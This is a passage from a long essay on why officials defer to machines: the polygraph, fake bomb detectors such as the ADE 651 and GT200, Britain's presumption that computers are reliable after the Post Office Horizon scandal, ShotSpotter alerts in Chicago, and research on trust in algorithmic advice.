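Following a machine protects an officer from blame only if other people accept its output as a good reason for a decision, and they often do, even when they know little about the machine. Historians have traced this to an ideal of science in which nobody's judgement affects the result, and to the needs of officials whose decisions outsiders can challenge. A machine's output can satisfy both without being accurate. Sellers and commanders gave an empty plastic case this authority, and English courts gave it to computers through a rule of evidence.

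### Results without human judgement

Mechanical objectivity is the ideal that a result is trustworthy because no human judgement was involved. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison described its rise in *Objectivity* (2007), using scientific atlases, the picture books that taught botanists and anatomists what to look for. Eighteenth-century atlas makers usually tried to show an ideal specimen, so an artist drawing a plant would leave out a torn leaf. By the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists had come to see such improvements as a vice. They turned to photographs, tracings and self-recording instruments to keep their own expectations out of the images.

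One of Daston and Galison's examples is Arthur Worthington, a British physicist who studied the splashes of falling drops. For nearly 20 years he drew what he saw in a brief flash of light, and his drawings showed symmetrical splashes. When he photographed the splashes in 1894, they were irregular. He then found that some of his earlier drawings had also shown irregular splashes, but he had set those drawings aside as defective.

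Worthington's case is a good argument for machines, because ideas about what a perfect splash should look like could not influence the camera. But Daston and Galison distinguish objectivity from accuracy. Some scientists preferred a blurred photograph to a sharp drawing because no artist had interfered with the photograph. In the twentieth century, people who read X-rays and brain-wave recordings again accepted that they needed trained judgement to interpret them. A detective who treats the top face on a candidate list as an identification relies on an ideal that many scientists qualified decades ago.

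A dowsing-type detector has only the appearance of mechanical objectivity, since its readings reflect the operator's expectations, which a camera would have kept out.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argues that officials want impersonal results mainly because of outside pressure. He gives this more weight than the common explanation that other fields copied the success of numbers in physics. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Officials whom legislators, courts or rivals distrust cannot rely on their opinion alone, as a trusted expert can, so they need a procedure that seems to leave no room for favouritism.

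The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, is one of Porter's main cases. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies attacked the Corps's calculations, and the Corps made its methods more uniform in response. British actuaries of the 1850s had more standing and could resist pressure for uniform methods. They told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace an actuary's judgement.

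If Porter is right, machines should appeal most to police forces that the public distrusts. But the Corps's opponents could, at least in principle, check its arithmetic, whereas a defendant usually can't check how secret software or a sealed detector works. These tools make a decision look impersonal but don't help outsiders challenge it, even though the original reason for wanting a rule was to make such challenges possible.

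### The lie detector in Berkeley

The polygraph is an early example of police adopting a machine partly because it made their judgement look scientific. Ken Alder tells its history in *The Lie Detectors* (2007). In the early 1920s, American police often beat suspects to get confessions, a practice known as the third degree. August Vollmer, the police chief of Berkeley, California, wanted an educated, professional force that relied on science. In 1921 one of his officers, John Larson, who had a doctorate in physiology, built a machine that continuously recorded a suspect's blood pressure and breathing on paper.

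The polygraph's paper chart looked like a laboratory result, and it gave the police an answer to critics who accused them of brutality. But an examiner still had to choose the questions, decide which reactions mattered and press the suspect about them. Alder argues that the machine made these judgements look like measurements. Examiners also tried to convince suspects that the machine worked by asking them to pick a playing card and lie about it, then using the machine to identify the card. Some examiners marked the cards to make sure they got it right.

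Leonarde Keeler, a younger associate of Larson and Vollmer, made the lie detector portable and sold it to police departments and businesses. Larson had wanted more research first, and he eventually called it a "Frankenstein's monster" that he had spent more than 40 years fighting.

In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected evidence from an early lie test based on blood pressure, because the relevant scientists had not generally accepted it. Most American courts stayed sceptical of the polygraph afterwards, while police and employers used it widely. Alder also emphasises that few other countries adopted it nearly as enthusiastically. The charts looked just as scientific elsewhere, so their appearance cannot fully explain the polygraph's popularity in America. Vollmer's need to reform a distrusted police force fits Porter's argument well, but the usefulness of confessions is another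 explanation for the same history.

### Advice from an algorithm

Historians can show why a machine's authority was useful to people, but an experiment can isolate its effect by changing only the label on a piece of advice. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore did this in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. Some of them believed the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

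weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. Logg and colleagues found similar preferences when people predicted the popularity of songs and romantic attraction.

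Logg and colleagues found good evidence that the word "algorithm" can add authority, but the effect has limits. When people chose between an algorithm's estimate and another person's, 88 percent chose the algorithm's, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own estimate. The researchers also tested 70 professionals who worked on American national security. These professionals gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Soldiers and detectives are probably more like these professionals than like the ordinary people in the study.

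Later research suggests that the effect depends on the task and on how researchers describe each adviser. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and trusted them more when a task was presented as more objective. Yoyo Hou and Malte Jung (2021) led people to prefer the algorithm in one experiment and the human in another by changing only the descriptions, which affected how competent each adviser seemed. These findings fit the results from the Dutch civil servants who did not favour an algorithm over a human expert, and from the volunteers whose face-matching shifted as much when a label came from a person as when it came from a computer.

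How much authority people give a machine therefore depends largely on what they hear about it, which gives sellers and senior officials plenty of influence.

### How the bomb detectors gained authority

The sellers of the bomb detectors described them in technical language. ATSC claimed that the ADE 651 worked by "electrostatic magnetic ion attraction" and could detect substances up to a kilometre away, even through walls. Global Technical's explanation of the GT200 cited two real kinds of magnetism. A physicist would find such claims absurd, but a police officer could not easily tell them from a true account of how an X-ray scanner works.

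Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an added sentence of neuroscience that did nothing to improve the reasoning. Ordinary readers and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying with the extra sentence, while experts did not. The students' reaction matters for security forces because a short technical course may teach people to recognise the vocabulary without teaching them to judge the claims.

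High prices may also have added to the detector's authority. Nordland reported in the New York Times in 2009 that Iraq had paid between $16,500 and $60,000 for each ADE 651. Rebecca Waber and colleagues (2008) gave 82 volunteers electric shocks before and after a dummy painkiller. Of those who read that the pill cost $2.50, 85 percent felt less pain afterwards, compared with 61 percent of those who read that its price had dropped to 10 cents. A high price could likewise make buyers and users expect more from the detector, though it could not make the device better at finding bombs. High prices also left more money for commissions and bribes, so buyers who paid them were not necessarily impressed by the device.

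Training gave users a certificate and a reason to think the device required skill. The two Mexican officers had certificates showing that they knew the procedure, although nobody had demonstrated that it could find anything.

British officials also added to the GT200's authority. In 2011 the BBC's *Newsnight* reported that an army team supporting exports had shown the detector at arms fairs, and that the British embassies in Mexico City and Manila had helped to promote it. A foreign officer who saw British soldiers demonstrating a British detector could reasonably assume that someone in the British army had tested it properly, although such help is a service to exporters and does not certify that a product works.

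Then local figures added their own endorsements. Al-Jabiri, the Iraqi general, told Nordland, "Whether it's magic or scientific, what I care about is it detects bombs." In Thailand, the GT200's defenders included Porntip Rojanasunan, the country's best-known forensic scientist and head of its forensic science institute. She acknowledged that she had never handled the device and relied on what her staff told her. Soldiers in the south probably found her reputation more persuasive than a British brochure, though she had no better evidence than they did.

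### The presumption that computers work

English courts have long presumed that mechanical instruments such as traffic lights and speedometers were working unless there is evidence that they were not. Since 2000 they have applied the same presumption to computers in criminal trials. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises it as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on its output must prove that it was working.

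Before 2000, the prosecution had to show that computer evidence was reliable even if the defence had not challenged it. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, partly because this was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex.

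The rule became notorious because of Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to account for any missing money. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and if the branch held less, the Post Office treated the difference as a loss. If a customer deposited £500 in cash and Horizon recorded it twice, the branch would appear to be £500 short even though no money was missing.

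The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that more than 900 sub-postmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the annual rate rose six- or sevenfold. The new software could have been exposing previously unnoticed thefts or indicating thefts that never happened. In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Courts overturned some of the convictions, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in May 2024.

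The presumption made computer evidence hard to challenge because the defendant had to find the fault. According to Computer Weekly, this burden fell on the side without access to the system, while the Post Office, which had access through Fujitsu, had no similar duty to reveal what might be unreliable. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, a speaker said that the Post Office disclosed no error logs for 18 years before 2019. Without those logs, a sub-postmaster could only deny that the money had gone missing, which did not distinguish an innocent person from a thief.

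Many defendants never went to trial. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double as she followed the Post Office helpline's instructions. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after prosecutors agreed to drop a theft charge, so no jury decided whether Horizon's figures were right.

It is less certain how much of the damage the presumption itself caused. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on Post Office Scandal, a website that has followed the cases closely, notes that its author knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. The presumption could still have mattered, because prosecutors who expect a court to accept a printout have no reason to prove that the software works. But this effect is hard to distinguish from a court simply believing the Post Office. According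 to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence properly, and argued that a different presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

The Post Office introduced Horizon across the country at about the time section 69 was repealed, so the rise in convictions could have come from the software, the change in the law or both.

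An older Post Office program called Capture is a better comparison. In March 2026 Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that Capture's program was wrong and ran from corrupted floppy disks. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that fewer than 30 cases were thought to exist, and that the Post Office was opposing the first to reach the Court of Appeal. Sub-postmasters used Capture in the 1990s, when section 69 still applied, so the older rule did not reliably protect people from bad software, perhaps partly because it was easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective could vouch for a shop's till system without being a computer expert.

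### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program, and to exclude text messages, photographs, phone extraction reports and breathalyser readouts. This distinction is blurred because a breathalyser also calculates its result. The ministry also left out civil cases, although the same presumption applies there, as a critic pointed out in another Lords debate published on Parallel Parliament. By September 2026 the ministry had not published its promised summary of the responses.

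Some peers tried to move faster. On 11 February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69. According to Parallel Parliament, she argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases. On 10 March she offered a more flexible version, which would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

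The usual objection is that nearly all criminal cases now involve computer evidence, so requiring proof of its reliability each time would cause long delays. Baroness Kidron used the same fact to argue the opposite, asking how evidence so pervasive could remain above the law, in a speech in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Parallel Parliament also records him saying that those countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. This answers the claim that stricter rules are unworkable, though it doesn't show that they catch more faulty software.

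The minister preferred to change the rules of court, and Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments. The bill, which left the presumption in place, became law on 29 April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). Two days later, the committee that writes the rules for criminal courts discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) show that it approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers.

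The draft was a modest one, meant to promote compliance with two existing sections of a 2003 Act, one of which requires proof that the information people fed into a computer was accurate. That requirement would help if a clerk had typed the wrong figure, but it would do much less about Horizon, where a sub-postmaster could enter everything correctly and the software could still get the total wrong. Kidron had already called the rules a "quick fix" and asked for a fuller review.

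Even this change has not appeared in the latest rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee had planned to put it in Part 20, which covers hearsay, but its *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change that part and left the presumption in place. According to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), the committee did not discuss computer evidence when it signed the rules. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that Lord Stockwood, a minister, has said work is under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion".

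### When is deference reasonable?

It is sensible to presume that an instrument works, because most do and few people could test one themselves. Parents generally rely on a thermometer to tell whether a child has a fever without checking its accuracy first. A soldier who refused to use any equipment without personally testing it couldn't do the job, and the soldier's doubts would usually be wrong.

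A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in the cases that reach court. Suppose that in one year software creates a false shortfall in 50 of 10,000 branches, and sub-postmasters steal money from another 50. The software's accounts are correct for 99.5 percent of branches. But investigators look only at the 100 branches with shortfalls, and the software is wrong about half of those. Presuming that it was working properly is therefore unreasonable when a sub-postmaster is on trial, even though it would be reasonable for a branch picked at random.

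Good evidence should also be able to overturn reasonable trust. Suppose a Thai soldier is 99 percent sure that the GT200 works, because the army issued it, and takes "works" to mean finding the right box three times out of four. In the Thai test, the device found it 4 times in 20. That result is about 530,000 times more likely if the device is guessing than if it works, so the soldier's odds should go from 99 to 1 in its favour to more than 5,000 to 1 against. The soldier's trust was reasonable at first, and would remain so if nobody passed on the result. A commander who knew the result and could order another test has much less excuse for trusting the device.

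People can normally trust instruments because someone else checks them. In Britain, inspectors test shop scales and petrol pumps, and the Home Office must approve a type of breathalyser before police can use its readings as evidence. The bomb detectors benefited from the trust that such checks have earned for other instruments, although no comparable check applied to them.

### Does authority keep a bad tool in use?

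Technical language, certificates and endorsements accompanied the bomb detectors everywhere, but this does not prove that they kept the devices in use. A convincing experiment would give officers the same useless detector, randomly vary whether it came with a certificate or a general's endorsement, and let them all see it fail a blind test. If officers who received the endorsement were more likely to keep using the detector, authority would be a cause. The label experiments randomise the source of advice, but they mostly measure people's first reaction, and research on algorithm aversion suggests that initial trust can collapse once people see errors.

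Real cases provide rougher comparisons. United Nations peacekeepers in Lebanon bought the ADE 651, as the Iraqi police did, but soon dropped it, so the seller's claims were not enough to keep it in use. Britain withdrew its official support in January 2010 with an export ban and public warnings, but Iraqi checkpoints used the device for another six and a half years. Its continued use therefore did not depend on British approval, though that approval may have helped to sell it.

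Commanders' support is harder to rule out. After the Thai test, the forensic institute and the narcotics board apparently stopped using the GT200, while the army, whose leaders still vouched for it, kept using it. But those leaders had bought far more of the devices than the other agencies and could order soldiers to carry them. Soldiers might have kept using the device because their leaders' endorsement persuaded them or simply because they were obeying orders.

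A device may stay in use because soldiers accept its authority or because they are ordered to use it. If authority is the reason, soldiers who stop believing in the device should abandon it or at least stop acting on its readings. Some Iraqi soldiers and police who had no confidence in the ADE 651 kept using it, which suggests that orders mattered more to them than the device's authority.

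## Do agencies keep these tools for reasons other than belief?

A soldier who doubts a detector may still carry it because of orders, and commanders may have reasons to keep giving those orders even if the device has failed a blind test. People sometimes confess when they think a machine can catch them lying, and officers can use a reading to justify a search that would otherwise be hard to defend. A device may also reassure troops, frighten attackers or bring in bribes for the officials who buy it.

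### Confessing to a machine

In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described the bogus pipeline, a way to get more honest answers with a fake machine. The experimenter attaches electrodes to participants and tells them that the machine can read their true attitudes from tiny muscle signals. To convince them, the experimenter secretly learns their answers to a few questions beforehand, then asks those questions and makes the machine display the answers. Participants then answer the questions that matter, often by predicting what the machine will show, and have little reason to lie if they expect the machine to detect it.

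In an early experiment by Sigall and Richard Page, white American students described black Americans less favourably when attached to the machine. *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found a reliable effect, which was larger when participants had to guess the machine's output. *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity* (Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley) found that more people also admitted to smoking frequently.

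In the attitude studies, researchers usually could not check the answers independently, so they assumed that the less flattering answer was the honest one. The smoking studies are stronger evidence because a chemical test can show who smokes. But participants in these studies risked only embarrassment, while a suspect who admits to a robbery risks prison. The jail study of voice stress analysis, in which few arrestees lied about drugs, is closer to police work, although the researchers had promised them confidentiality.

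### Polygraph results and admissions

The marked playing cards that some early polygraph examiners used were effectively a bogus pipeline. But the polygraph does measure something, and how well it works depends on the question. The National Research Council examined 57 studies of tests about a specific incident, most of them mock crimes. It concluded that such tests separate liars from truth-tellers "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who have not learned to manipulate their reactions. It also thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in real cases than in the studies.

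An employee in a screening test may face a broad question, such as whether he or she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. This is harder to answer than "Did you take the file home yesterday?" because an honest employee might remember a careless remark at lunch and not know whether it counts. The National Research Council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging answers to screening questions.

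An agency can change how strong a reaction counts as failing a polygraph test, but catching more spies means failing more innocent employees. The National Research Council illustrates this tradeoff with an example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies.

| How the agency sets the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5 percent |
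| To limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5 percent |

With the second setting, eight spies pass and may then attract less suspicion than before. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Doctors can usually follow a positive result from an imperfect screening test with a more accurate test, but no such test exists for lying. The National Research Council therefore advised agencies that insisted on screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

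Later reviews have not settled the argument. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, reviewed the research and, excluding inconclusive results, estimated accuracy at 89 percent for tests about one incident and 85 percent for tests covering several issues. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar concluded that the quality of the research had changed little since 2003 and that the National Research Council's conclusions still stood.

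One reason for the disagreement is that studies of real cases often use confessions to establish who was guilty. Suppose police toss a coin for each of 200 guilty suspects, and 100 of them "fail". Examiners press only those 100, and 40 confess. Nobody presses the 100 who passed, so none of them confesses. A researcher who counts only confirmed liars will find that the coin was right in all 40 cases.

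The polygraph's defenders make a better argument when they say that admissions are valuable however the examiner obtains them. A job applicant may disclose a crime that a background check missed, and a suspect may say where the weapon is. Investigators can check such statements, unlike a reaction on a chart. The National Research Council accepted that screening probably produces admissions, but thought that both admissions and deterrence depend on what people believe about the test.

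Those beliefs can also make an innocent person confess. In 1973 Peter Reilly, an 18-year-old in Connecticut, came home to find his mother murdered. Police gave him a polygraph test and told him he had failed. He began to doubt his memory and signed a confession, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. A judge later ordered a new trial, and prosecutors dropped the case after it emerged that their files contained evidence placing him elsewhere.

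In 1996, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel showed that false evidence can lead innocent people to confess. They asked students to type letters on a computer and warned them not to press one key. The computer then crashed by itself, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. About half signed a confession, but when an accomplice claimed to have seen the student press it, more than 90 percent signed. Admitting to a typing mistake is much easier than admitting to murder, but a failed polygraph could put the same kind of pressure on a suspect as the false witness did.

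The risk is probably greatest for innocent people who already look guilty. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars if others believe they are guilty. They would then be more likely to fail the test, and examiners would press them harder.

### The polygraph in American government

American law treats the polygraph inconsistently. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using it to screen staff but exempts the government. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, partly because experts disagreed about its reliability. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in a dissent that the Defense Department itself relied on the test extensively. The department could reasonably reply that a result too weak for a trial may still help an investigation, provided the investigators then look for other evidence.

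The Department of Energy ended routine polygraph screening of applicants and employees in October 2006, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007). Intelligence agencies kept the practice, and *New DNI Guidance on Polygraph Testing Against Leaks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2015) describes instructions for asking their staff about leaks, including leaks to the media.

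Agencies' use of polygraphs against leaks has grown since 2025. Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) reports that the FBI confirmed it was testing employees to find out who had talked to the press. A directive reproduced in *DHS Secretary Kristi Noem's Anti-Leak Polygraph Directive Disclosed* ordered examiners at the Department of Homeland Security to ask in every test about unauthorised contact with the media and non-profit organisations. Some of the leaks were minor. *Trump Administration Using Polygraphs to Investigate Unclassified Leaks* quotes a Reuters report that managers in several departments announced tests after unclassified information appeared in the news.

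In 2026 the Pentagon used polygraph tests to look for the source of reports that the war with Iran was depleting American munitions. Those tested included high-ranking officers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages*. Loving (2026), in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, reports that roughly 50 people were tested on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers.

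The polygraph should do better in a leak investigation than in routine screening, because a leak is a specific incident. But if one of 50 people tested is the leaker and the test performs as in the first row of the table, it has an 80 percent chance of catching the leaker, and on average about eight innocent people will fail too. Someone who fails has only about a 9 percent chance of being the leaker. If the test were set as in the second row, it would rarely accuse an innocent person but would miss the leaker four times out of five.

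The Pentagon's polygraph tests make more sense as a way to frighten people. In 1971, while trying to stop leaks, President Nixon told aides that he did not know how accurate polygraphs were but knew "they'll scare the hell out of people". Schneid (2026) writes in *What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* that the recent tests show how far the department will go to stop unauthorised disclosures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had earlier reported a draft plan for random polygraph tests at the Pentagon. Random testing is a poor way to find a particular leaker, but it gives everyone a reason to worry.

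Fear of the tests can also harm an agency. A former head of an FBI field office said polygraph testing had put "morale in the toilet", according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI is the latest agency to deploy polygraph testing in leak investigations*. Defense One's *The Trump administration's lie-detector campaign is more likely to hurt than help* (2025) argues that the tests may discourage staff from speaking frankly to each other and divert effort from better investigations. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026), who had a 27-year career in the CIA, warns against the certainty that the tests can seem to convey. There is little public evidence on whether the tests reduce leaks. To find out, an agency would need to compare leaks before and after testing, or between departments that do and do not test, but it rarely knows how many leaks there were.

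### A reason to stop someone

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones used to detect gunshots. When several microphones pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from, and a company employee listens to the recording before alerting the police. In 2018 Chicago signed a three-year contract worth $33 million. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined the 50,176 alerts to which police responded between January 2020 and May 2021.

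Officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 alerts, which is 9.1 percent of all alerts and 10.9 percent of those with an outcome recorded by the city. The inspector general could link only 1,056 alerts to a documented stop, and officers recovered at least one gun in 152 of these cases. Poor records may have hidden other stops.

Some officers also used the alerts to justify stops that had nothing to do with a particular gunshot. The inspector general found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter without an alert number, and read a sample of 72. In ten of them, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for stopping or searching someone. In one of these stops, a man had sworn and made a rude gesture at the police, who then noticed a heavy object in his hoodie pocket. They wrote that they thought it could be a gun because of the many alerts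 and the gang activity nearby. He had no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who had run away and thrown a loaded pistol onto a roof.

The US Supreme Court has held that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but that officers may take it into account. A long list of alerts helps show that an area is dangerous, and an alert caused by a firework lengthens the list just as a gunshot does. Only areas with sensors can have such a list. In Chicago, 12 police districts had them, so equally frequent gunfire elsewhere would not have counted against residents in this way.

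SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that finding no evidence does not make an alert false. A gunman may pick up the spent cartridge cases, and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. This objection is fair, and the inspector general's figures do not establish a false alarm rate of about 90 percent. SoundThinking also says the system alerted police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911.

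SoundThinking puts the false alarm rate at 0.5 percent across its customers, citing an analysis by the firm Edgeworth Analytics. But that analysis relied on police departments to report errors. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether someone fired a gun there, and so has no error to report. The real rate must therefore lie between the two figures, but neither method shows where. In New York, the city comptroller's 2024 audit found that police had confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts as shootings in the months it sampled. The rest may or may not have been gunfire.

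SoundThinking also argues that officers would stop relying on the system if it kept sending them on pointless calls. That might be true of how they respond to alerts, but it is much less likely to be true of how they use the alert count to justify stops, because they can still cite the count even if many of the alerts were wrong.

Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had promised during his campaign to end the contract, announced in February 2024 that Chicago would not renew it. A majority of the city council voted to let the police keep the system, and the police superintendent also supported it, but the city switched it off that September. Its supporters mostly argued that it brought help to wounded people sooner. That argument relies on the alerts for detection, so it holds only if they are accurate.

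The GT200 detected nothing, but it also gave soldiers and police a reason to detain people and search houses. According to Corruption Tracker's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam*, Mexico's Supreme Court has indicated that GT200 readings should not be grounds for searching a home. Because the antenna tends to point where its operator already suspects something, almost any hunch could become an official reason for a search.

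### Amulets and scarecrows

While Thailand's National Anti-Corruption Commission was investigating purchases of the GT200, one of its members, Surasak Srivichien, defended the device. According to Thai PBS World, he said its value could not be measured in money alone and compared soldiers' faith in it to the faith some people have in amulets. If soldiers in the field believed in it, he said, they would think it worth the price. The commission went on to rule against nearly 100 suspects, according to a later Thai PBS World report.

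His comparison is less strange in Thailand than it may sound elsewhere, because many Thai soldiers wear amulets for protection. The Nation Thailand's *Army Commander Receives Sacred Shirts for Troops* (2025) describes a general accepting 500 shirts and 1,500 scarves for troops on the Cambodian border. A revered monk had blessed them, and they were meant to raise morale. Soldiers who feel protected may be calmer and more willing to patrol, which is a real benefit.

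Unlike an amulet, the GT200 influenced which cars soldiers searched. A soldier who trusted it might wave a car through because the antenna stayed still. Soldiers also used it on people, and some of the people it pointed at went to prison. It was a poor purchase even as a charm, because the army paid about 900,000 baht for each one, while villagers donated the protective shirts.

Deterrence is a stronger argument for keeping the detector, since a bomber who believes in it may stay away. The worse the device makes the soldiers' own search, the more bombers it has to deter. Suppose that 100 people plan to drive bombs through a checkpoint, and that soldiers choosing cars by eye would catch 50 of them. If the soldiers instead followed an antenna that pointed at one car in five at random, they would catch only 20% of those who came. The device would have to deter at least 38 bombers for fewer bombs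 to get through than without it. If the soldiers ignored the antenna and searched as carefully as before, deterring even one bomber would be a gain.

The deterrence argument would justify giving soldiers a detector they know is fake, much as a shop might put an empty camera housing outside. Telling the soldiers could let the secret out, though in Baghdad it was hardly a secret after newspapers reported American doubts about the ADE 651. An official who believes the device deters attacks has a motive to deny bad test results in public, so such denials are even weaker evidence that the official thinks it detects bombs.

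### Bribes in Iraq

Aqeel Turaihi, the inspector general of Iraq's interior ministry, said there were "strong indications of corruption" in the deals to buy the ADE 651. The National's *Purchase of 'useless' Iraq bomb detectors 'was corrupt'* reports that he had sent his findings to the interior minister and to parliament's integrity commission.

According to Musings on Iraq (2011), a blog on Iraqi politics, Interior Minister Jawad Bolani stopped the prosecution of six officers over the import of the detectors and blocked further investigation in late 2010. Article 136(b) of Iraq's criminal procedure code made this easy. *Sustaining Progress in a Time of Transition* (2011), a report to Congress by SIGIR, the American inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, explains that the article let ministers block legal action against their subordinates. Ministers used it at least 178 times in 2010.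 Police did not arrest General al-Jabiri until February 2011, after Bolani had left office. A court later sentenced the general to four years in prison for corruption.

The amount of the bribes is much less certain. Corruption Tracker writes that SIGIR estimated in 2011 that 75 percent of McCormick's revenue went to bribes, and Tufts University repeats the claim in the same words. But the discussion of corruption in SIGIR's April 2011 report does not mention the detectors, and a reader commenting on Musings on Iraq that year credited the figure to the Iraqi ministry's own inspector general. Both attributions could be partly right, because SIGIR regularly interviewed the inspector general and could have passed on his estimate. The figure is best treated as an estimate of uncertain origin, perhaps by one well-placed official.

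The total to which the three-quarters share applies is also uncertain. Musings on Iraq says that Baghdad bought about 1,500 detectors for $122 million, while Corruption Tracker says it bought at least 5,000 for £53 million. Three-quarters of the first total would be about $90 million, and three-quarters of the second would be about £40 million.

The prices are better evidence of corruption than the 75 percent figure. Iraq paid many times McCormick's lowest price for each device, and an honest official who believed in the ADE 651 would still have wanted the lower price. Bribery explains why an official might avoid testing a device before buying it, and why he might defend it for years, since withdrawing it would invite questions about the contract. It does not explain the behaviour of soldiers at the checkpoints, who had no share in the money.

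### Telling belief from convenience

One way to test whether people believe in a tool is to see whether they risk their own safety on it. Carrying a GT200 is weak evidence of belief, because a soldier can carry one and still take other precautions. Stronger evidence would be a commander who regularly drove down a road checked only with the GT200, or a bomb disposal team that stopped using other precautions after a negative reading. Thai troops who complained that relying on the device put them in danger plainly did not want to take that risk.

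Willingness to take a blind test is also evidence of belief, since someone who knows that a device is fake has good reason to avoid one. The two Mexican officers were confident before theirs, which suggests that they believed in the GT200. Their army's earlier refusal of a test is harder to interpret. A confident commander may see no need for a test, while one who has lost confidence may want to avoid admitting a bad purchase or may think that following the device is safer for his career.

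Researchers could also study what happens when a tool no longer helps officers justify stops. If courts stopped letting Chicago officers cite the number of alerts in an area, officers who sincerely took that number as a sign of danger should remain just as cautious there. Those who used it mainly to justify stops would have to find another reason or make fewer stops.

What an agency does with people who pass a polygraph is a clue to why it uses the test. If it trusts the test, it should consider them less likely suspects and concentrate on others. If it keeps retesting them until someone confesses, it is probably using the polygraph for the pressure it creates.

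## What reduces over-trust, and what gets a tool withdrawn?

An operator who checks a face-search program's suggestions more carefully can prevent wrongful arrests, because the program is often right and the operator only has to catch its mistakes. More careful checking doesn't help a soldier using a GT200 bomb detector, because its readings contain no information. Researchers have tested several ways to reduce over-trust in useful tools, with mixed results. Useless tools have to be withdrawn, which, judging by the bomb detectors, is harder than proving that they don't work.

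### Training that includes failures

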